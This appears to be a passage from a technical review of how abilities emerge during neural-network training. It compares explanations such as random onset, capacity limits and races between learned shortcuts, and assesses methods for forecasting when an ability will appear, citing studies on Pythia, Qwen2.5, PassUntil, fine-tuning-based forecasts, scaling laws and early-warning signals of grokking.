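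Training many large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, randomly reinitialized its last attention layer and output layer, and continued training. They repeated this with 80 seeds on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most of the models scored near zero because they did not reply in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the models split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher.

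The groups also appeared in the loss on MMLU, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. The distribution of ordinary training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak. Two models' training loss curves could therefore look the same even if only one model had learned the format.

With 10% MMLU in the mixture, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached the higher group with every seed. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model's size. But the larger model trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so they differed in both size and amount of training. Training the smaller model for five passes would show how much of the difference is due to size.

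### Random onset or two end states

At the end of training, networks trained with different random seeds may fall into two groups, one with a skill and one without it. This can happen in two ways. Every network may eventually learn the skill, with some learning it sooner by luck. Or there may be two stable end states, and a network that settles in the one without the skill stays there.

The table compares invented examples of each. In the first, every network has the same small chance of acquiring the skill at each step, and takes an average of 200,000 steps to do so. In the second, 53% of networks will acquire the skill, after an average of 10,000 steps, and the rest never will.

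| Training steps | Share with the skill, random onset | Share with the skill, two end states |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 7% | 41% |
| 150,000 | 53% | 53% |
| 1,500,000 | More than 99.9% | 53% |

An experimenter who tests every network only at step 150,000 cannot tell whether the networks that lack a skill will never learn it or just need more training. Training longer or testing checkpoints saved earlier in the same runs would distinguish these cases. If networks are still acquiring the skill at a steady rate near the end of training, the ones that lack it are probably just slow. If all the successes came early, the failures are more likely to be permanent.

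In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when skills appear during training. They used Pythia, a set of language models with public weights from throughout training, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. One task was to complete a repeated list of numbers. Models of the same size learned this at widely different steps, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Some small models had not learned it by the last step, 143,000, but all ten models with 160 million parameters had, as had all ten with 410 million.

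Random onset predicts this pattern, and it would also mean that longer training lowers the size threshold for repetition. The evidence is incomplete because no Pythia run continued past step 143,000, and ten seeds per size are too few to measure how the rate of new successes changes late in training.

Baherwani and colleagues also traced the delay to the models' attention patterns. The probability of the correct token jumped between two saved checkpoints, just as several attention heads learned which tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, the earlier model gained most of the ability, which showed that the rest of the network was nearly ready.

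In a synthetic version, a transformer had to predict the next state of a row of cells from the three nearest cells in the previous state. With 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned almost at once when Baherwani and colleagues guided its attention towards the right cells. They call such tasks "unlearnable" at this length. However, the plateau before learning grew steadily longer as they added cells, and all runs stopped at 10,000 steps, so the limit near 512 cells is probably an apparent threshold set by the training cutoff.

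On other tasks, training seems more likely to lead to one of two end states. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?" A network can learn the correct rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary, or a wrong rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules give the right answer on every question in the training data. Of the 80 six-layer models, each trained from a different seed for 600,000 steps, most learned the correct rule and scored 100% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, while some scored 0%.

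The tasks differ in whether a failed network still makes errors in training. A Pythia model that cannot repeat a list has a higher loss on any text with repetitions, so gradient descent keeps pushing it towards the skill. A network with the wrong question rule makes no errors on the training questions, so the loss on them does not push it towards the right rule. The same applies to the addition networks that could not handle 40 digits, since they had already fitted the shorter numbers and trained without weight decay. More training steps would probably not help them, although nobody has extended those runs to check.

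Zhao and colleagues also infer a minimum capacity from the smallest size at which any seed succeeds. For addition, none of the 200 seeds generalized at the smallest sizes, so a success rate above about 1.5% is unlikely there. If generalization began at random times, a success rate below 1.5% within the 30,000-step limit would mean an average wait of at least two million steps. The smallest networks may be unable to learn addition, or they may need much longer training.

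### A critical size near 7 billion parameters

Some papers claim that a size threshold is a phase transition in the physicist's sense. Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, treat the tokens in a text as interacting spins. The O(N) model generalizes the Ising magnet, and each of its spins is an arrow that can point in many directions. Sun and Haghighat define an energy from the dot products of the tokens' vectors, and this energy is low when the tokens are strongly related.

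Sun and Haghighat had Qwen2.5 models of six sizes generate text at different temperatures. Above a temperature of about 1.2, every model wrote nonsense. The energy of this nonsense stayed high in the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but in those with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion it fell again as the temperature rose. Sun and Haghighat interpret this as an emergent ability of larger models to recognize nonsense and put the critical size at about 7 billion parameters.

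The evidence for a transition with model size comes from six models, three on each side, with one training run per size. No model has between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the change could be anywhere in that range and could be gradual. Testing whether the transition sharpens with system size would also require a second variable to represent system size, because the number of parameters is already the control parameter.

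The training budget hardly varies either. Sun and Haghighat found the same division in math and code versions of Qwen2.5, which were trained on more data. According to the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), the code models were trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. Even if all of these were added to the original 18 trillion, training would be only 1.3 times as long.

A simpler possible cause is whether a model shares its input and output matrices. A language model needs one matrix to turn tokens into vectors and another to turn its final vectors into token probabilities. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) shows that the models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters use the same matrix for both, while the 7-billion model has two separate ones. The code models change at the same size, with separate matrices at 7, 14 and 32 billion. Sharing a matrix changes the geometry of the token vectors,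 which the energy measures. Because the critical size coincides with this design change, comparing the code models cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of sharing. Training a 3-billion model with separate matrices and a 7-billion model with a shared one would separate them.

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, reports phase transitions from a comparison of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. When the models reasoned about law, the number of dimensions needed to describe their internal states was 501 for the smaller model and 274 for the larger. For science and mathematics, the number hardly changed. Two model sizes are too few to show whether a change is sudden. The models also came from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so they may have differed in training as well as size.

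None of these studies varies the training budget by a factor of ten or repeats training with new seeds. Du and colleagues varied model size and the number of tokens widely but did not report repeated seeds, and Zhao and colleagues used many seeds but a fixed limit on training. Combining the two designs near a threshold would be feasible for models of Pythia's size.

### Emergence during reinforcement learning

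Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The model writes out a solution, and a program checks only the final answer, giving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Long, self-correcting solutions often appear during training, although nobody shows the model how to reason step by step.

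Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, borrow terms from the freezing of liquids to describe how language models learn to reason. In their account, reasoning is a walk through a network of states, and training strengthens the paths that lead to right answers until most states have one nearly certain next step. They compared three systems: a random network with trainable transition probabilities, a transformer with 14,000 weights that solved a sliding puzzle, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In all three, the success rate first rose quickly while solutions got shorter, then rose slowly while solutions got longer.

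The agreement suggests that the two stages do not depend on the details of language models. But the stages occur within a training curve, and the three systems are different kinds of system, not one system at a series of sizes. Hu and colleagues note that the curves' shapes depend on the starting model and the number of training problems. Their experiments do not test for a phase transition in any control parameter. If training freezes the network of states, the aging test from the section on glasses could measure that freezing.

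One of their results does show dependence on history. Briefly training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on worked solutions improved it if competing paths were still unsettled, but the same training after the paths had frozen made it forget skills it had learned. This is evidence that something in the network becomes hard to reverse, which could not be seen from a score alone.

A limited training budget can easily create a threshold here, because a model learns only from answers it already gets right now and then. Let p be the chance of a right answer and let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), with θ an adjustable number. The simplest form of reinforcement learning moves θ in the direction that increases the average reward, which gives

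dp/dt = k·p²(1 − p)².

With k = 1, the success rate takes a time of about 108 to reach 50% from a starting chance of 1 in 100, about 1,010 from 1 in 1,000, and about 10,000 from 1 in 10,000. The learning time is inversely proportional to the starting chance, whereas in the logistic equation from the first section it grew only logarithmically as the starting chance shrank.

Suppose a pretrained model's starting chance of solving a problem rises smoothly with its size. After a training time of 1,100, models that started above about 1 in 1,000 will have learned to solve the problem, while the others will hardly have improved. On a plot, reinforcement learning will seem to work only above a certain size. Ten times as much training would lower the boundary to a starting chance of about 1 in 10,000. More training would keep lowering it, because in this equation a model with any positive starting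 chance eventually learns to solve the problem.

Practical methods differ from this equation. Hu and colleagues' method compares several answers to the same problem, and the model learns nothing from a problem when all of its answers are wrong. With 16 answers and a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, all 16 are wrong 99.8% of the time. Learning time may depend more or less strongly on the starting chance than in the simple case, so researchers would have to measure it.

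To find out whether a size threshold in reinforcement learning is real, researchers would need to vary the pretrained model, the number of reinforcement-learning steps and the seed separately. They should also measure the success rate before training, with enough attempts to detect a rate of 1 in 10,000. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses models with 100 million parameters and synthetic reasoning problems, a scale at which this experiment is practical. If the failing models had no successes in 100,000 attempts and still had none after ten times as much training, the lack of a necessary skill would explain the failure better than too little training.

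## Forecasting when an ability will appear

A developer whose model lacks an ability usually wants to know whether more training, a larger model or different data would produce it. The answer depends on why the ability is missing.

### Four forecasts for one missing ability

Suppose a model with one billion parameters trains on 100 billion tokens and then answers none of 200 test questions correctly. The developer is considering extending the run to a trillion tokens. The four cases below use invented numbers, but all are consistent with the score of zero.

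If convergence is slow, the ability is already growing, and researchers can use its growth rate to forecast when it will appear. Suppose very sensitive measurements put the odds of a right answer at 1 in a million after 50 billion tokens and 1 in 100,000 after 100 billion. If the odds keep growing tenfold every 50 billion tokens, the model will answer half the questions correctly at 350 billion. But the same two measurements also fit a power law in which the odds grow tenfold each time the number of tokens doubles, and in that case the model won't answer half correctly until 3.2 trillion. A third measurement at 150 billion tokens would show which forecast fits better, since the odds would be 1 in 10,000 under the first and 1 in 26,000 under the second.

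Extra training steps don't help when the model's capacity is the limit. If an ability needs a loss below 2.0 under the invented formula from the previous section, a model with one billion parameters will never acquire it, because its loss can't fall below 2.05. A model with 10 billion parameters gets below 2.0 after about 3.1 trillion tokens. Enlarging the model without adding data also fails, because at 100 billion tokens the data term alone keeps the loss above 2.05.

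In a race, the model learns a shortcut that removes most of the errors that would have taught it the ability. For example, if this error signal halves every 20 billion tokens, and the odds of success start at 1 in 100 million and grow by a factor of 100,000 in total, the odds are about 1 in 1,400 after 100 billion tokens and never exceed 1 in 1,000. If a change to the data makes the signal fade half as fast, the total growth factor becomes 100,000 squared, and the odds become even at 93 billion tokens, within the original budget.

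If onset is random, the developer can forecast only the probability that an ability will appear. Suppose one of 20 copies with different seeds has the ability after 100 billion tokens. If the chance of gaining it stays the same throughout training, another copy has about a 40% chance of having it after a trillion tokens. If none of the 20 has it after 100 billion, the chance after a trillion could be from zero to 78%, at 95% confidence. For larger models, Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting both the likelihood that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run.

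| Explanation | Same model after a trillion tokens | Another way to get the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow convergence | Present, if growth stays exponential | A faster learning recipe |
| Capacity limit | Absent | More parameters, with enough tokens |
| Race | Absent | A recipe that slows the shortcut |
| Random onset | Present with some probability | More seeds |

Extending the run to 200 billion tokens would already help distinguish slow convergence from the race, because the odds grow tenfold or a hundredfold under slow convergence but only by about 40% in the race. A capacity limit is harder to recognize, because the success rate can rise for some time before it levels off. Detecting random onset requires training with several seeds, since a single run may show no progress until it succeeds.

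### Measuring very small success rates

These forecasts need success rates so low that an ordinary test records them as zero. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures them with a method called PassUntil. The model answers the same question repeatedly, with random sampling, until it has given r right answers, where r is 1 or 2. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Sampling stops after about 100,000 attempts even if the model hasn't given r right answers.

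They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using up to 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with N parameters, they assumed a success rate of

P = e^(−c·N^(−α)),

which makes log(−log P) a straight line in log N. They fitted c and α to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rate of the largest one. One version fitted a single curve to each test. The other fitted a curve to each question and used the loss on the correct answer to help with the hardest questions.

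| Test | Actual | Single curve | Curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Writing programs, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05% is the best of its four results. The same method was off by 19% on the emoji task, where the single curve did better. Forecasting a success rate of a quarter of a percent to within 19% is still impressive, because most tests would not detect the ability at all. The forecasts don't reach far ahead, though, because the largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times as much compute.

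The method did less well on eight tasks that require a model to follow unusual patterns in its examples. On five of them, the success rate grew faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues fitted curves to the results on these tasks but did not predict them. PassUntil also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing hides small improvements.

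Hu and colleagues suggest that growth accelerates when a second circuit takes over. Suppose one circuit has −log P = 8·N^(−0.2) and another has −log P = 20·N^(−0.6), where P is the success rate, N is the number of parameters in billions, and logarithms are natural. At one billion parameters, the first circuit succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts and the second about twice in a billion, so no practical amount of sampling would detect the second. At 100 billion parameters, extrapolating from the first circuit predicts a success rate of 4%, but the second reaches 28%. Their only evidence for this mechanism is that a two-circuit formula fits the curves better.

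A model that fails all 100,000 attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of 3 in 100,000. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that the chance of at least one success in many attempts does not predict or bound what a model can do after further training.

### Fine-tuning to bring the onset forward

Another method changes the model instead of the measurement. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models on a task by training them further on examples of it. These models began to beat guessing at a higher pretraining loss, and so earlier in pretraining, than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning data, they began to do so even earlier.

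They used saved checkpoints of the OpenLLaMA models. For each task they fitted accuracy to a flat line that bends upward once the pretraining loss falls below a value E, and described how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the predicted onset without fine-tuning. The fits used only the 3-billion-parameter model and were tested on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tasks, the predicted loss at onset was within 0.1 of the true value.

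Snell and colleagues then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method worked. It could predict the onset with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model for MMLU and 3.9 times less for school math problems, but only 1.9 times less for a test of common sense and 2.3 times less for a test of grammar. For the math problems, one forecast failed even though an earlier and a later one succeeded. The method also correctly predicted that a second version of the models, trained on different data, would reach the onset on MMLU at a higher loss when both versions were measured on the same text.

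On a harder programming test, Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear in Llama 2 models at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this prediction because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion. The loss differs by 0.15 between 70 and 325 billion parameters, so at this scale a prediction within their tolerance of 0.1 could still be wrong about model size by nearly a factor of three. They also assumed Llama 2's training data, and training on more tokens might reduce the number of parameters needed.

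### How reliably scaling laws predict test scores

Forecasts can reach further once an ability is visible. Snell and colleagues contrast their own forecasts, which covered a fourfold increase in compute, with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which covered a thousandfold increase but only for abilities that smaller models already had.

Later work disagrees about how reliable such forecasts are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that scores on only 18 of them followed a simple function of pretraining loss. Scores on the others jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. The pattern could also change with the experimental setup. A test of common-sense questions gave a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, and changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which training data looked better.

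In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) report better results from 130 runs with a consistent recipe. They predicted accuracy directly from compute, extrapolating up to 6.7 times beyond the compute of the models they fitted, with an average error of about 2 percentage points on 12 tests. The worst error was 5.6 points, on school math problems. A second formula treats parameters and tokens separately, so it can account for training a model of fixed size on more or fewer tokens. Its average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points.

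The two results are compatible, since one recipe is easier to extrapolate than a mixture of setups. But when Krajewski and colleagues fitted the direct law, they left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. That rule would have excluded the billion-parameter model in the example above, so their success is little evidence that an onset can be predicted.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that, for the models and test it studied, forecasts were useful only when the largest model used in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. A more flexible method may reduce the error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a network trained to extrapolate accuracy curves had an average error of 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula.

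Poor tuning can make an ability seem to need a larger model than it does. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried random training settings, such as learning rates, on models of different sizes. They came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss with 7.9% of settings for models with 4 million parameters and 28.1% for those with 134 million. An experimenter who tries four random settings per size will therefore miss the good ones 72% of the time with the small model and 27% of the time with the large one. A skill that needs a nearly optimal loss would then seem to require the larger model.

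### Warning signals from physics

Ecologists and climate scientists try to predict sudden changes by looking for critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from disturbances. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) reviews the usual signals, including larger fluctuations and stronger correlations from one moment to the next. If the recovery rate r falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the variance grows tenfold and the correlation between successive steps, e^(−r), rises from 0.90 to 0.99.

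These signals should appear if an experimenter slowly lowers the weight decay towards the value at which the two-weight network acquires a feature. But in an ordinary training run, the settings may stay fixed while the network is on a plateau. In the logistic equation from the first section, skill grows at a constant relative rate throughout the plateau. No recovery rate falls towards zero before the steep climb, so an experimenter cannot use slowing down to predict it.

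Rising variance may give little or no warning of a jump over a barrier. In the first-order landscape from the first section, the best state changes at r = 0.1875, but the old valley remains until r = 0. If noise carries the system out at r = 0.15, the variance has risen by only about 25% since the transition. If r is constant, the valley doesn't change at all before the jump. *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021) points out that many sudden changes resemble first-order transitions, but the standard warning signals belong to second-order ones.

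Studying only runs that jumped makes early warning signals seem more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows that systems which jump by chance tend to have rising variance beforehand, even when their conditions have not changed. A study of networks that grokked therefore needs a comparison group of networks that did not. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in systems with many dimensions the signals may appear only very close to the transition, which may make jumps in large networks harder to forecast.

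### Tests during training

*Thermodynamic Weight Decay* (Pandey, 2026) found that the variance of attention scores peaked before grokking in all ten seeds on modular addition. A model trained with an optimizer that responded to this signal grokked at epoch 2,802, while one trained with the ordinary optimizer had not grokked by the end of the 4,000-epoch budget. But across the ten seeds, a version of the new optimizer saved only 257 epochs on average, or 6%. This implies that grokking took about 4,300 epochs on average without it, so the model that failed to grok may have needed only slightly more than 4,000.

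A measure of curvature gives a much earlier warning. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, trained a network on two batches in both orders and compared the resulting weights. The difference rose before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked on a task with nested brackets, and in 11 of 12 on a task of translating commands into actions. In the slowest runs, it rose only 3% to 10% of the way to grokking. Such an early warning does little to predict when grokking will happen, since a rise at step 5,000 could be followed by grokking at step 50,000 or at step 167,000. For modular arithmetic, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) found that the size of this measure could be used only in retrospect to separate operations that grok from those that don't.

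*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports the most careful test, which counted false alarms as well as successes. Howe trained 30 small transformers, differing only in their seeds, which formed induction heads between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm went off when the score of an earlier part of the circuit, a head that attends to the previous token, passed a fixed threshold. The induction head formed about 975 steps after the alarm, and a forecast interval 300 steps wide contained the onset in all 15 held-out runs. The training loss gave only about 50 steps' notice.

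Halving the learning rate or the batch size made the gap between the alarm and the ability's onset about 2.3 times as long, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio. The new rule was that the onset should come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and it did in all five runs of a new test. But the alarm also went off in all ten runs that could not form the ability, in a language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. Requiring early signs of copying at the same moment removed these false alarms.

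Howe counts an alarm as correct if the run would succeed with a larger budget and false if the run cannot succeed. On grokking in modular arithmetic, no method kept false alarms below 5%, because networks that could not grok showed stronger signs of progress than networks about to grok. A general signal that needed no knowledge of the task had seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice but failed on new runs. The successful forecasts relied on knowing which circuit forms first, which is unknown for most abilities.

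*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) also used a precursor, and predicted when induction would begin in six held-out models with a median error of 5%. This accuracy is hard to reconcile with Dong's description of the onset as a rare jump over a barrier. If the entire wait were for a single random event, and averaged 10,000 steps, half the runs would finish before step 7,000 and a tenth would take more than 23,000. Most of the wait must therefore be less random than that.

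In some of Dong's experiments, the ability failed to form, and more training of the same kind may not help. The ability formed in all ten runs above a minimum share of suitable training text and in none of the twelve below it, although longer runs could lower that minimum. Models that had trained too long on plain text before the switch never acquired the ability. Resetting the weights that determine which tokens the attention heads attend to let the models acquire it in all six cases.

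### The cost of each error

Treating an unconverged result as a limit leads people to underestimate later models. If the developer in the example reports that a billion parameters are too few when convergence is merely slow, a competitor could get the ability by training the same model on 3.5 times as many tokens. A safety team that relied on the report would have no safeguards ready. Developers have made a related mistake with whole training plans. According to Lourie and colleagues, an influential 2020 scaling law implied that parameters should increase much faster than data, and early language models were undertrained as a result. Later work traced this partly to how researchers had tuned and warmed up their small models.

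A forecaster who assumes that every threshold reflects slow learning will predict abilities that never appear. If the cause is instead a capacity limit or a lost race, extending the example run to a trillion tokens uses nine times the original compute, and the model still doesn't gain the ability. The developer may also overlook the larger model or the change of data that would have worked, and a safety team may prepare for the wrong model.

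In the example, a reasonable compromise is to extend the run to 200 billion tokens and continue only if the odds of success have at least tripled. This rule distinguishes slow convergence from the race with a tenth of the compute of the full run. It would wrongly stop a run with random onset, where the next 100 billion tokens have the same chance of success whether the developer uses them on the old run or on a new seed.
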